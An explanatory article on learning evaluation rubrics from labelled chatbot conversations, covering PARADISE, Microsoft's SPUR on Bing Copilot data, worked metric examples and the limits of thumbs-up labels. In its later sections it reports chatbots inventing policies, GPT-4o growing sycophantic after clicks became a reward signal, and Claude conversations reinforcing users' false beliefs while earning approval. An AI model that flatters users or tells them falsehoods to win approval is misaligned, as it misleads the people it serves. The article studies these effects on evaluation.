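# Learning evaluation rubrics from labelled good and bad model outputs

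## What it means to learn a rubric from examples

A rubric is a list of criteria for scoring a piece of work. Teachers use rubrics to mark essays and exams, and developers of large language models (the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) have borrowed the idea to score what their models write. Often a person writes the rubric. Learning one from examples instead means giving a language model outputs already labelled good or bad and having it propose criteria that distinguish the two groups.

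Each such statement is a criterion, such as "the answer gives concrete steps". A reader of the output can judge it true or false, or rate it on a scale. In their survey of the field, *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, Chen, Han and colleagues (2026) require a rubric to have an explicit structure and plainly worded criteria that are independent of one another and that different evaluators can check with the same result. Independence is probably the hardest to achieve, because an answer that solves a customer's problem will usually also give concrete steps.

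A person could check whether each conversation meets each criterion, but when there are thousands of conversations, a language model does it. This model is called the judge, and its answer on one criterion for one conversation is called a verdict. The method needs a judge because, as *ExecRubrics* (2026) points out, no program can directly compute whether a long descriptive sentence is true of a text.

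A labelled example is an output, or a whole conversation, marked good or bad by a user, an annotator or a model, or based on some later outcome. People building a rubric should set aside some of these examples as a held-out set and use them only to test the finished rubric. A rubric will nearly always look better on the conversations it was built from than on new ones, so its scores on the former are a poor guide to how well it will work on the latter.

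The method has four steps. In extraction, a language model reads labelled examples and proposes criteria that might explain the labels. These criteria form a candidate pool, usually full of near-repeats, and merging replaces each cluster of near-repeats with a single criterion. Each remaining criterion then gets a weight, which multiplies the judge's verdict on it. To apply the rubric, the judge checks every criterion on a new conversation. The weighted verdicts are added up, and the conversation counts as good if the total is above a threshold.

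### Two hundred support conversations

In a hypothetical example, a company has 200 conversations between customers and its support chatbot, and the customers marked 100 of them good and 100 bad. Three criteria remain after extraction and merging, and the judge has checked every conversation against each one.

| Criterion | Holds in good conversations (of 100) | Holds in bad conversations (of 100) |
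|---|---|---|
| A: solves the stated problem | 80 | 30 |
| B: gives concrete steps | 70 | 30 |
| C: invents a company policy | 5 | 25 |

A and B are signs of a good conversation, and C is a sign of a bad one. None of them is fully reliable, since 20 customers were content even though the chatbot had not solved their problem, and 30 were unhappy even though it had.

The crudest possible rubric consists of A alone and labels a conversation good whenever A holds. It labels 110 conversations good, and 80 of those really are. Precision is the share of the rubric's "good" labels that are correct, here 80/110, or 73%. Recall is the share of the truly good conversations that the rubric finds, here 80/100, or 80%. F1 combines the two in a way that punishes a low value of either:

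$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}} = \frac{2 \times 0.727 \times 0.80}{0.727 + 0.80} \approx 0.76$$

Accuracy, the share of all labels that are correct, is (80 + 70)/200, or 75%.

The same arithmetic works for finding bad conversations. C alone flags 30 conversations, 25 of which are bad. Its precision is 83%, but its recall is only 25%, so its F1 is 0.38. Customers are very likely to be unhappy when the chatbot invents a policy, but most unhappy customers are unhappy for some other reason.

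An F1 of 0.76 is only 0.09 higher than a rubric would get by labelling all 200 conversations good, which gives a precision of 50%, a recall of 100% and an F1 of 0.67. For this reason, many papers report macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for each label. Criterion A has an F1 of 0.76 for the good label and 0.74 for the bad label, so its macro-F1 is 0.75. Labelling everything good gives F1 scores of 0.67 and 0, so its macro-F1 is 0.33.

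### The alternatives

The company could also have asked its support staff to write the rubric. Experts write rubrics on a large scale in fields where mistakes can do serious harm. According to Chen and colleagues, 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for 5,000 dialogues in HealthBench, a test of medical chatbots. That is almost ten criteria per dialogue, and the expense of this work is the main reason researchers look for automatic methods.

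Paying an expert to write the rubric does have an advantage, though, because an expert can write a criterion for a mistake that no chatbot has made yet. A learned rubric depends on what is in the examples. If none of the 100 bad conversations had contained an invented policy, no extraction method would have produced criterion C. But an expert's list can miss what users react to. In *Interpretable User Satisfaction Estimation for Conversational Systems with Large Language Models*, Lin, Neville and colleagues (2024) warn that the instructions a person writes for a judge may not match how people converse with the system, in which case they bias the judge's labels.

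A quicker alternative is to skip the rubric, paste a few labelled conversations into the judge's prompt and ask for the label of a new one, which takes minutes. But Lin and colleagues point out that a handful of conversations cannot cover all the ways people show that they are pleased or annoyed. This approach also produces no list of criteria that anyone could read, dispute or correct. The pasted examples do, however, keep detail that a one-line criterion leaves out.

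A team can combine written criteria with graded examples. In *Autorubric*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) had a judge apply 27 ready-made criteria to students' answers in college chemistry exams. On 819 held-out decisions, the judge agreed with the human graders 78.0% of the time, and 80.7% once the prompt included five graded answers. Adding these answers brought 54 decisions into agreement with the human graders and 32 out of agreement.

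A classifier is a model trained by adjusting its internal parameters until its outputs match the labels. On the same chemistry data, a small language model that an earlier team had trained this way on about four fifths of the 1,240 graded answers reached 86.8%, well above the judge. A reward model is similar but outputs a continuous score. Developers usually train it on preference pairs, meaning two answers to the same prompt, one of which someone has marked as better. Both kinds of model can pick up regularities that nobody has put into words, which is also why neither explains its output. Lin and colleagues criticize reward models in particular for this.

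They also need a lot of labels. Ryan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) report in *AutoMetrics* that a reward model usually needs thousands. One of their own tasks has only 100 product descriptions, each with a thumbs up or down. They measured how well each method's ranking of the outputs agreed with the human ratings, using a scale (Kendall's τ) where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. A language model trained on the labels scored 0.05. Criteria proposed by a language model and weighted by a regression scored 0.33 with one judge and 0.38 with another. These scores are modest, and the learned criteria did not always do better than the trained model. On a set of 72 travel plans, they scored slightly below zero with the weaker judge, while the trained model scored 0.22 with a very wide margin of error.

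The gap between the approaches is smaller with thousands of labels. *LLM-guided Plan and Retrieval* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2025) compared all the approaches on three collections of 1,000 task-oriented dialogues each, two about bookings and information requests and one about film recommendations. Each approach had to label individual user turns as satisfied, neutral or dissatisfied. The study used 80% of the data for training and 10% for choosing among versions, and held out the remaining 10%.

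| Macro-F1 on held-out dialogues (%) | MWOZ | SGD | ReDial |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 with three examples in the prompt | 43.8 | 42.7 | 45.1 |
| SPUR: learned rubric, applied by a language model | 36.4 | 32.1 | 42.3 |
| ASAP: best of the trained classifiers | 54.9 | 62.5 | 60.0 |
| PRAISE: learned criteria with fitted weights | 57.3 | 63.2 | 63.9 |

PRAISE, Kim and colleagues' own system, beat the best classifier by 0.7 to 3.9 points while keeping a readable list of up to 50 criteria. For each criterion, a language model writes sample sentences that a user might say, and the system measures how similar a real user's words are to those samples, so it doesn't need a judge. SPUR, Lin and colleagues' system, came last, but the test hardly suited it. SPUR sorts whole conversations into two groups, and Kim and colleagues had to use it turn by turn and add a neutral band in the middle. The table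 is therefore decent evidence that learned criteria with fitted weights can match a trained classifier, but rather weak evidence about rubrics that a judge applies.

Applying the rubric also costs more than running a trained classifier. Rao and Callison-Burch recommend a separate call to the judge for each criterion, so that its assessment of one does not affect the next. Scoring the 200 support conversations on three criteria therefore takes 600 calls, while a trained classifier needs 200 much cheaper ones.

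### PARADISE

The practice of fitting weights to people's satisfaction is older than the language models that now do the rest of the work. It goes back to Walker, Litman and colleagues (1997), in *PARADISE*, who wanted to compare spoken dialogue systems such as telephone services for train times. Earlier researchers had studied two of these. One asked callers to confirm every detail and succeeded more often, and its dialogues ran about twice as long. Nobody could tell whether the extra success was worth the extra time. Walker and colleagues proposed to let the callers' own ratings settle the exchange rate. Their formula is

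$$\text{Performance} = \alpha \cdot \mathcal{N}(\kappa) - \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i \cdot \mathcal{N}(c_i)$$

Here κ (kappa) is task success. It compares the details that caller and system exchanged, such as the departure city, with the details the task called for, and corrects for matches that would occur by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{P(A) - P(E)}{1 - P(E)}$$

P(A) is the observed share of matches, and P(E) is the share expected by chance. With 79.5% observed and 7.9% expected by chance, κ is 0.777. The terms $c_i$ are costs, such as the number of utterances in total or the number spent repairing a misunderstanding. The function $\mathcal{N}$ puts everything on a common scale by subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation. For example, if the mean is 38.6 utterances and the standard deviation is 18.9, a dialogue of 23 utterances gets −0.83.

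Linear regression finds the weights α and $w_i$ that bring the formula closest to users' satisfaction ratings from a survey. Walker and colleagues illustrated this with made-up data for 16 users. Task success had a weight of .40 and repairs had a weight of .78. The number of utterances dropped out of the equation, partly because it was so closely correlated with the number of repairs (0.91) that it added little.

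They then scored how each system handles a misheard departure city. The cautious system had a normalised success of .71 and normalised repairs of .72, so its score was .40 × .71 − .78 × .72 = −.28. The other system had lower success (−.71) but far fewer repairs (−.94), and scored .45. On these weights, callers would rather accept some failures than go through many repairs. With the weights set, the developers can score further dialogues without another survey, as they could with a learned rubric.

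PARADISE already has most of the parts of a learned rubric. Satisfaction ratings serve as the labels, success and costs serve as the criteria, and the regression supplies the weights. It also has some of the same problems. Walker and colleagues warned against applying a fitted formula to other systems or tasks, and Hajdinjak and Mihelič (2006), in *The PARADISE Evaluation Framework*, showed how much the formula can change. They ran two experiments with a weather information service, with 76 and 68 users. For the part of the system that steers the conversation, the two fitted equations had no predictors in common. Part of the difference may be real, because a human operator steered the conversation in the first experiment and software did so in the second.

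A recent revival of PARADISE shows a different weakness: weights fitted to satisfaction predict how satisfied users are, which can differ from how accurate the answers are. Pourghasemi Fatideh, Baldwin and colleagues (2026), in *Accuracy and Satisfaction in Multi-Turn LLM Dialogues for NFR Assessment*, had software developers ask an AI assistant whether a medical-records program met legal privacy requirements. They fitted the PARADISE formula to 32 of the dialogues with 21 candidate predictors, and the final equation kept three. Long responses and frequent handing over of information lowered satisfaction, while initiative by the assistant raised it. Task success was not among the three. The developers rated the assistant's verdicts on the requirements at 3.27 out of 4, but the F1 of those verdicts against experts' answers was only 0.381. The exact weights are not very reliable, because 21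 candidates are too many for 32 dialogues, but the gap between ratings and accuracy does not depend on them.

In all of this work, the researchers chose the predictors beforehand, such as the number of repairs, and someone often had to tag the transcripts by hand. A language model can now read the labelled conversations and propose the criteria, and a language model judge can check a criterion as loose as "invents a company policy" without any hand tagging.

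Ryan and colleagues' system is close to PARADISE, but it generates or selects the measures itself. A language model writes ten single criteria and five longer scoring guides from a description of the task and fewer than 100 human ratings. The system adds two judges with specially tuned prompts and a selection from a bank of 48 existing measures. It puts all the scores on a common scale, as Walker and colleagues did, and sets their weights by regression on the human ratings. A researcher using PARADISE in 1997 would have had to think of counting invented policies before the regression could give them a weight.

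## A complete example from Bing Copilot

SPUR (Supervised Prompting for User satisfaction Rubrics) came last in the comparison of task-oriented dialogues above, but it did much better on the data for which Lin and colleagues designed it. Most of the team worked at Microsoft, and their main data came from Bing Copilot, the company's general-purpose web chatbot, where users can click a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down. SPUR learns a rubric from conversations that users rated this way, then predicts the ratings of new ones. It consists of three prompts for GPT-4, which is now several generations old, and requires no model training. Later work on rubrics for chatbots, such as *RUBICON Rubric Based Evaluation of Domain Specific Human AI Conversations* (2024), uses SPUR as a point of reference.

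### The three prompts

The first prompt is for extraction and covers one conversation at a time. If the user clicked thumbs-up, the prompt includes that fact, and GPT-4 has to summarise how the user expressed satisfaction, in at most three reasons. The reasons must be based on the text of the conversation and must not overlap or mention the click. If nothing the user wrote expresses satisfaction, GPT-4 should return NONE. For a thumbs-down, Lin and colleagues use the same prompt with "dissatisfaction" in place of "satisfaction".

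GPT-4 thus knows the label beforehand and only has to explain it. In slightly simplified notation, it looks for the patterns that are most probable given both the conversation and its label:

$$\hat{s}_i \approx \underset{s \in \mathcal{S}}{\operatorname{arg\,max}_k}\; P(s \mid C_i,\; y_i = +1), \qquad k \le 3$$

Here $C_i$ is the conversation, $y_i = +1$ means a thumbs-up, and $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of all the ways users might show satisfaction. The formula only expresses what the prompt should achieve, and nobody calculates these probabilities.

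This step never gives GPT-4 a liked and a disliked conversation to compare side by side, so the model may well attribute satisfaction to something that is just as common in conversations people disliked.

The second prompt merges the reasons, separately for satisfaction and dissatisfaction. The full list would not fit into GPT-4's input, so Lin and colleagues split it into batches of 100. From the first batch, GPT-4 writes a rubric of up to ten criteria, which should be concise, mutually exclusive and centred on the user. It then receives the second batch, followed by these criteria, and writes a new list of ten. This repeats for each remaining batch, and the last list is the final rubric.

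No one counts how often each reason occurs, so GPT-4 has to judge which ones are common. A criterion from an early batch also has to be kept through more rewritings than one from a late batch, so the order of the batches could affect the result. Lin and colleagues do not test whether it does. The process was short in their main experiment, where the 400 or so training conversations from Copilot give at most 1,200 reasons, or about a dozen batches for the two rubrics together. The smallest of their other data sets supplied fewer than 60 training conversations, so each of its rubrics probably came from a single batch.

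In the third prompt GPT-4 acts as the judge. It receives a new conversation and both rubrics, and answers yes or no to each of the twenty criteria. For every yes, it adds a score from 1 to 10 for how likely the behaviour is to affect the user's overall satisfaction or dissatisfaction. A no counts as 0. The total is

$$R = \sum_{i=1}^{10} r_{s_i} - \sum_{j=1}^{10} r_{d_j}$$

where $r_{s_i}$ is the score on the i-th satisfaction criterion and $r_{d_j}$ the score on the j-th dissatisfaction criterion. R can range from −100 to 100.

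The impact score acts as a weight, but the judge assigns a new one for each conversation, whereas the regression in PARADISE set one weight per predictor for all conversations. SPUR also puts all twenty questions into one call, which takes little compute but goes against Rao and Callison-Burch's advice to ask about each criterion separately.

### What the criteria describe

One of the satisfaction criteria for Copilot is gratitude, which covers thanks and compliments to the chatbot. Others are asking follow-up questions, sharing personal details and accepting the chatbot's suggestions. The dissatisfaction criteria include "The user repeats their query or request multiple times" and "The user changes their topic or query abruptly".

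Nineteen of the twenty criteria begin with "The user", and most of them describe the user's behaviour. This is partly because Lin and colleagues asked for criteria centred on the user. The judge's instructions are also to evaluate what the user wrote and to use the chatbot's replies only as context. A few of the dissatisfaction criteria fit badly with those instructions, because the judge can hardly decide whether the user received an irrelevant answer, or one that was too long and technical, without assessing the answer.

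SPUR therefore cannot score a reply before a user has reacted to it. It is also unlikely to catch mistakes that users don't notice. In the support example, a customer who believes an invented refund policy will probably thank the chatbot, which will raise R. This is acceptable in a system for estimating satisfaction, but a company that wants to know whether its chatbot gives correct answers would need other criteria.

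### Scoring one conversation

Suppose a user asks Copilot for a vegetarian lasagne for six. She writes that the recipe looks great and asks whether she can make it the day before. The reply contains baking instructions with a different oven temperature. She politely points out that the recipe had 180 degrees and the new instructions have 220. Copilot gives the right temperature without acknowledging the mistake, and she thanks it and leaves. The judge might score this invented conversation as follows:

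| Criterion | Counts towards | Impact score |
|---|---|---|
| Gratitude: thanks the chatbot | Satisfaction | 7 |
| Positive Feedback: uses positive words | Satisfaction | 5 |
| Follow-up: asks for more information | Satisfaction | 4 |
| No Frustration: expresses no negative emotion | Satisfaction | 4 |
| Correction: corrects a mistake politely | Satisfaction | 3 |
| Task Request: asks for something within the chatbot's abilities | Satisfaction | 3 |
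| Errors: points out a mistake and gets no acknowledgement | Dissatisfaction | 6 |
| The other thirteen criteria | | 0 |

The satisfaction scores add up to 26 and the dissatisfaction scores to 6, so R is 20, and the prediction would presumably be "satisfied".

Her message about the temperature adds 3 points for satisfaction and 6 for dissatisfaction. The criteria within each rubric should not overlap, but GPT-4 writes the two rubrics separately, so a criterion in one can overlap with a criterion in the other. Another 7 points come from No Frustration and Task Request, which probably hold in almost any calm conversation. Someone who asks an ordinary question, gets a useless answer and leaves without replying could therefore still score above zero.

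Zero may therefore be too generous a threshold. Lin and colleagues do not state which one they used, although every precision, recall and F1 score in their paper depends on it. They did check the individual criteria against users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. All ten satisfaction criteria had higher average scores in liked conversations, and all ten dissatisfaction criteria had higher average scores in disliked ones. All twenty were significantly related to the ratings, so even Task Request carries some information about whether users liked a conversation.

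### Results on four data sets

Lin and colleagues tested SPUR on 50,000 Copilot conversations and on MWOZ, SGD and ReDial, the three collections of task-oriented dialogues that Kim and colleagues later used. For those three, Lin and colleagues derived each conversation's label from existing labels of single turns. To see what was possible with few labels, they trained on only 0.8% of the Copilot data and 5% of each of the others. The test sets contained 80% of the data.

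The scores are weighted F1, which averages each label's F1 score in proportion to how common the label is. Doing badly on a rare label therefore lowers weighted F1 less than it lowers macro-F1.

| Weighted F1 (%) | Bing Copilot | MWOZ | SGD | ReDial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 with a plain prompt | 68.3 | 53.6 | 71.9 | 57.0 |
| GPT-4 with two labelled examples | 61.9 | 44.8 | 66.2 | 49.4 |
| GPT-4 with hand-picked features | 57.7 | 38.1 | 54.4 | 49.5 |
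| Linear regression on embeddings | 73.3 | 29.1 | 39.4 | 33.6 |
| ASAP: better of two trained classifiers | 58.4 | 52.5 | 66.3 | 58.3 |
| Ready-made reward model | 52.7 | 40.7 | 58.6 | 48.2 |
| SPUR | 75.4 | 59.0 | 72.6 | 66.3 |

SPUR came first on all four datasets. On Copilot, it beat the plain prompt by 7.1 points and the regression on embeddings (lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text) by 2.1. Its accuracy on Copilot was 77.2%, compared with 73.7% for the plain prompt. Its lead over the next-best method was 8.0 points on ReDial, 5.4 on MWOZ and 0.7 on SGD. The SGD test set has only about 1,300 conversations, so chance could easily produce a difference that small.

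It is hard to say how stable the other margins are. According to the paper's results section, each score is the average of five runs with different splits of the data, but according to the appendix, every experiment ran once. Neither gives a measure of spread, and with so few training conversations, which ones were used could matter a good deal.

Microsoft's own account of the work, *Learning from interaction with Microsoft Copilot (web)*, gives a second set of figures for Copilot. SPUR has a weighted F1 of 77.4 there and the plain prompt 74.1, a gap of 3.3 points, which is less than half the gap in the paper. The reward model scores 17.8, against 52.7 in the paper. The 52.7 is inconsistent with the precision of 43.6 and recall of 52.0 that the paper also gives, because F1 can never exceed the average of the two. The methods rank in the same order in both sets of figures, but the benefit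 of a learned rubric on Copilot is better described as between three and seven points than as exactly seven.

Adding two labelled conversations to GPT-4's prompt lowered its score on every data set, by 5.7 to 8.8 points. Lin and colleagues write that the examples cover too few cases and tend to bias GPT-4's decision. This finding is narrow because they tried only two examples. In the chemistry exams of the previous section, five graded answers improved the judge's agreement with human graders.

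The hand-picked features, which came from earlier research on the quality of chatbot responses, did even worse than the examples on three of the four data sets and about as badly on ReDial. A list of criteria evidently doesn't help in itself, and an unsuitable list can be much worse than none. Lin and colleagues take the gap between these features and SPUR as evidence for learning the rubric from data. That is plausible, but the features concern the chatbot's responses, while SPUR's criteria mostly concern the user's reactions. A hand-written list of user reactions would have been a fairer comparison.

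### Using a rubric from another chatbot

A better test of learning from the data keeps the method the same and changes only the source of the rubric. Lin and colleagues applied the Copilot rubric to the three task-oriented collections, then applied to each collection a rubric learned on that collection. Switching to the collection's own rubric raised weighted F1 by 20.8% on MWOZ, 9.5% on SGD and 9.2% on ReDial.

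It isn't clear whether these are percentage points or relative gains, but the main conclusion is the same either way. If the scores with each collection's own rubric are those in the table above, the Copilot rubric scored either 38 or 49 on MWOZ, where a plain prompt with no rubric scored 53.6. On SGD it scored 63 or 66, against 71.9 for the plain prompt. The Copilot rubric matched or somewhat beat the plain prompt only on ReDial. Copying the Copilot criteria for a customer service chatbot may therefore work less well than simply asking GPT-4 whether the customer was satisfied.

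The criteria for MWOZ show why. MWOZ consists largely of conversations in which people book hotels, restaurants and trains. Six of its satisfaction criteria and eight of its dissatisfaction criteria have no counterpart in the Copilot rubric. For example, users show satisfaction by accepting a booking without asking for alternatives, or by confirming its details with a positive expression. They show dissatisfaction when they have to compromise on what they wanted, when several bookings fail, or when they have to ask for basic details that the system should have offered. Copilot's criteria include missing images and a lack of humour or creativity, which presumably matter little to someone booking a train.

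### Lower costs and more data

SPUR needs a long GPT-4 call for every conversation it scores. Copilot users had already had more than five billion conversations, so scoring all of them this way was infeasible. Lin and colleagues tried replacing the GPT-4 judge with a small classifier for each criterion. GPT-4 first judges a set of conversations. A logistic regression, a simple statistical model for yes-or-no outcomes, then learns to predict those judgements from the conversations' embeddings. The classifiers take very little compute to run.

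They did this for two of the twenty criteria. They measured AUC, the probability that the classifier scores a randomly chosen "yes" conversation higher than a randomly chosen "no" conversation, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The best classifier reached 0.975 for Gratitude and 0.916 for Negative Feedback. An off-the-shelf sentiment model reached only 0.85 and 0.74, so the criteria are more specific than general positive or negative mood. These figures measure agreement with GPT-4, and the classifiers would learn any mistakes in its labels. Gratitude and open annoyance are also among the easiest criteria to recognise from a few words, and a criterion such as receiving an irrelevant answer would probably be harder.

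Lin and colleagues ran the two classifiers on live conversations for a week and compared the results with users' clicks on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. Users gave positive feedback more often through the buttons and negative feedback more often in what they wrote. A company that counted only the clicks would therefore overrate its chatbot.

In the last experiment, Lin and colleagues used 100,000 Copilot conversations, with between 400 and 90,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. SPUR did best with small training sets. With larger ones, the best method was a regression that combined the 20 rubric scores with the 1,536 numbers of the conversation's embedding. It beat SPUR alone and the trained classifier ASAP. It also beat the same regression on embeddings alone, so the rubric scores contain information that the embeddings lack. A neural network used in place of the regression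 over-fitted and did much worse.

The comparison is a little unfair to SPUR on the largest training sets. Learning the rubric from more than 10,000 conversations was too expensive, so Lin and colleagues reused its score at 10,000 for the larger sets. But the reversal more likely happened because ten criteria per side can hold only limited detail, however many conversations they come from, while a regression with over 1,500 inputs can keep improving. The regression also gives each criterion a fitted weight, as PARADISE did. Its predictions are harder to explain, though, because much of each one comes from numbers that no one can interpret, even if a developer can still look up the 20 rubric scores.

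### Later uses and tests

Researchers soon began to use SPUR's total as a measure of satisfaction in its own right. Palta, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2025), in *Speaking the Right Language*, applied it to 25,033 Copilot conversations to study what happens when a user knows more about a subject than the chatbot seems to. They rated the user's and the chatbot's expertise on a five-step scale. The satisfaction score became negative once the user was one step ahead, and kept falling as the gap widened. The effect was modest, with the difference in expertise explaining 11% of the variation in the score. GPT-4 models produced both the expertise ratings and the satisfaction scores, so some of the correlation could come from how those models judge conversations.

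Palta and colleagues describe the rubric as human-validated and cite Lin and colleagues for the details. But Lin and colleagues compared SPUR's output with satisfaction labels. They don't report having people check the judge's verdicts on individual criteria.

Shi, Wang and colleagues (2024) ran this kind of check on a modified version of the rubric in *WildFeedback*. They kept nine criteria for satisfaction and nine for dissatisfaction, and had GPT-4o apply them to single user messages in WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. Agreement with human experts, measured by κ, was 0.69 for signs of satisfaction and 0.50 for signs of dissatisfaction, which Shi and colleagues consider similar to agreement between people. The verdicts are therefore usable but far from perfect, especially on dissatisfaction, which developers usually most want to find. Only about 12.8% of the 148,715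 multi-turn conversations contained any of these signs, so a rubric about users' reactions has very little to work with in the rest.

Thumbs are not available everywhere either, and Check Point's *Reading Between the Lines* concerns satisfaction in chatbot conversations without labels.

Two later studies used SPUR as a baseline, and both changed the task. Kim and colleagues applied it to single turns. They labelled a turn neutral when R fell between −k and k, and chose the k that gave the best F1 on separate validation data. On SGD, SPUR's accuracy was 48.4%. Labelling every turn "satisfied" would have done about as well, since 47.6% of all labelled turns in the collection are satisfied. GPT-4 with three examples in the prompt had a higher macro-F1 than SPUR in all three collections. Lin and colleagues had found the opposite for whole conversations, using two examples.

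Kim and colleagues suggest that a method for evaluating whole conversations may not suit single turns. This seems right, because a user has many chances during a long conversation to say thank you, repeat a question or complain. A single turn may contain only one of these behaviours or none. Most of the twenty scores are then zero, and R can hardly separate three classes.

Wang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized Turn-Level User Conversation Satisfaction Benchmark*, also studied single turns, but asked how satisfied a particular user was with each reply. Their participants planned recipes, gifts, trips and courses of study with a chatbot in Chinese and rated each reply from 1 to 5. The test covered 6,474 replies to 90 users, and a rating of 3 or lower counted as dissatisfied. A judge with a rubric learned in the style of SPUR identified dissatisfied turns with an F1 of 0.30, the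 best result among judges given no information about the individual user. The same model scored 0.17 with a plain prompt and 0.27 with examples.

An F1 of 0.30 is still very low. About 16% of all the rated replies in the collection left users dissatisfied, and at that rate, labelling every reply "dissatisfied" would give an F1 of 0.27. But the test differed from SPUR in several ways. The judge was Qwen3-8B, a small model, whereas Lin and colleagues had chosen GPT-4 because smaller models were poor at scoring each criterion. Qwen3-8B listed the criteria that applied and gave one overall verdict, without any impact scores or total. Wang and colleagues then converted that verdict to a rating of 4 or 3, which helps explain why its correlation with users' actual ratings was only 0.13, the lowest of the five judges that had no information about the user. The judges were also apparently given each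 conversation only up to the reply being rated, which left out the user's reaction to it. Most of SPUR's original criteria depend on that reaction.

Wang and colleagues' own evaluator used the same small model but also received a summary of how the user had rated earlier replies on other tasks. It reached an F1 of 0.37 and a correlation of 0.36. People evidently differ in what satisfies them and how strictly they rate, and a single rubric for everyone cannot account for this.

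## What the labels good and bad stand for

A label usually measures something narrower than quality. A thumbs-up records that a user was pleased enough to click a button, but the company may want to know whether the chatbot's answer was true or solved the problem. *LLJ Cards* (2026) provides documentation templates in which people who use language models as judges define the concept they want to evaluate, then state separately how they measure it and where that measure falls short. Anyone who collects labels for a rubric also needs to distinguish the concept from the measure.

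The rubric depends on what the labels measure. Thumbs ratings from Copilot users led to criteria about thanking the chatbot and repeating questions. In *RUBICON*, Biyani, Bajpai and colleagues (2024) labelled conversations with a debugging assistant by whether it gave the programmer concrete help, and one of their criteria is "provides a code snippet as a solution". Some of this difference comes from the prompts, because Biyani and colleagues told GPT-4 to look for progress on the task. But extraction works by explaining the labels, so a quality that doesn't affect the labels will enter the rubric only by chance.

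Wrong labels do most damage when the mistakes have a pattern. Random mistakes only blur the picture. In the support example, criterion A ("solves the stated problem") holds in 80% of good conversations and 30% of bad ones. If one customer in ten had hit the wrong button, the figures would be 75% and 35%. With equally large groups and a share $e$ of wrong labels in each,

$$\text{observed gap} = (1 - 2e) \times \text{true gap}$$

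so the gap shrinks from 50 points to 40, and a larger set of examples can make up for that. It can't make up for mistakes that go mostly in one direction.

### A pleased user with a false answer

Suppose a customer asks whether she can still return headphones after 45 days. The chatbot invents a 60-day policy, and she clicks thumbs-up. A week later the shop refuses the return. Her click accurately measured her satisfaction at the time, but not whether the chatbot had helped her. She approved the answer because of the invented policy, which is the fault the company would most like to catch.

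Enough customers like her could reverse the effect of a criterion. In the support example, 30 conversations contain an invented policy, and customers marked 25 of those bad. If 15 of these 25 customers had believed the chatbot and clicked thumbs-up, invented policies would occur in 20 of the 115 good conversations (17%) and 10 of the 85 bad ones (12%). A regression on criterion C alone would award points for inventing a policy, and more clicks of the same kind would make the company more confident in that result.

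*Who's in Charge?* (2026) found a similar pattern in real conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude. Conversations that could distort a user's beliefs, values or actions received thumbs-up at a higher rate than the baseline. In one group of about 50 cases, users had come to believe elaborate falsehoods, such as coordinated police surveillance, and had acted on them by ending relationships or sending confrontational messages. Most still believed the falsehoods, and some thanked Claude. SPUR's rubric for Copilot would probably give such a conversation a high score, because it gives points for gratitude and for accepting suggestions "without hesitation, resistance, or challenging it". *Who's in Charge?* treats uncritical acceptance as part of the problem.

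The timing of the label matters too. In another group of about 50 cases, users had sent partners or relatives messages that Claude had drafted or coached, and many regretted it immediately. Users typically reply to such drafts with words like "perfect", so they could rate the same draft good when they receive it and bad the next day. Both kinds of case were very rare, although the researchers could detect regret only when users expressed it in the same conversation.

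Training on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks can make the problem worse. According to OpenAI's *expanding on sycophancy*, an April 2025 update to GPT-4o added these clicks as a reward signal. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users and agree with them. The post doesn't show how much the clicks alone contributed. OpenAI still considers them useful because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. That seems right, and it suggests trusting the bad labels more than the good ones.

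### Thumbs and single turns

A set of examples built from clicks leaves out users who complain in writing but don't click, so its "bad" half may lack some of the most common complaints. In Lin and colleagues' live Copilot data, complaints were more common in users' writing than in their clicks. The true difference was probably larger, because a user who silently rephrased a question three times and gave up would not have counted as complaining.

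Labels for single turns cover more of the conversation, but someone then has to combine them into one label, as Lin and colleagues did for the three task-oriented collections. If all the non-neutral turns agreed, they gave the conversation that label, and if every turn was neutral, they labelled it neutral. If a conversation contained both satisfied and dissatisfied turns, they kept only the part before the first contradiction and used the first non-neutral label.

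A traveller might be satisfied with a hotel in turn 2, then have a train booking fail in turns 4, 5 and 6. This rule cuts the conversation off before turn 4 and labels it satisfied. A majority vote or the last label would make it dissatisfied, which is probably how the traveller would rate it.

The rule helps extraction because the remaining text always fits its label. But it removes the mixed conversations from the test data, which are presumably the hardest to judge. SPUR's scores on these collections may therefore overstate how well it judges complete conversations, although the comparison with other methods is still fair if they all used the same shortened versions. Lin and colleagues don't report how many conversations they shortened. After the conversion, MWOZ had 560 satisfied and 524 dissatisfied conversations, and ReDial had 822 and 463. A rule that gave more weight to the end of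 a conversation could change those numbers considerably.

### Annotators and preference pairs

An annotator can apply a definition that users have never heard of. In Biyani and colleagues' study, two authors, both software engineers, labelled 100 conversations between C# programmers and a debugging assistant. They discussed the first 20, labelled the next 20 independently to check their agreement, and divided the remaining 60 between them.

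They agreed on 17 of the 20, which the paper reports as a reliability of 0.85 and calls "almost perfect". That phrase comes from a scale for κ, the chance-corrected measure that PARADISE used for task success, and there it applies only above 0.80. Two people who label at random, each calling half the conversations good, will agree half the time, so

$$\kappa = \frac{0.85 - 0.50}{1 - 0.50} = 0.70$$

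which is good but clearly lower. The assumption of equal halves is reasonable, because the paper's results imply that exactly half of its test conversations were good. If both engineers had called 80% of the 20 conversations good, κ would be only 0.53. Twenty conversations are also very few, and the result is compatible with a true agreement rate anywhere from about 64% to 95%.

Disagreement between engineers limits how well a rubric can match their labels. If their true rate of agreement is 85%, a rubric that copied one engineer's labels perfectly would match the other's only 85% of the time. Biyani and colleagues acknowledge that the labels are subjective and that errors in them could affect the learned rubric.

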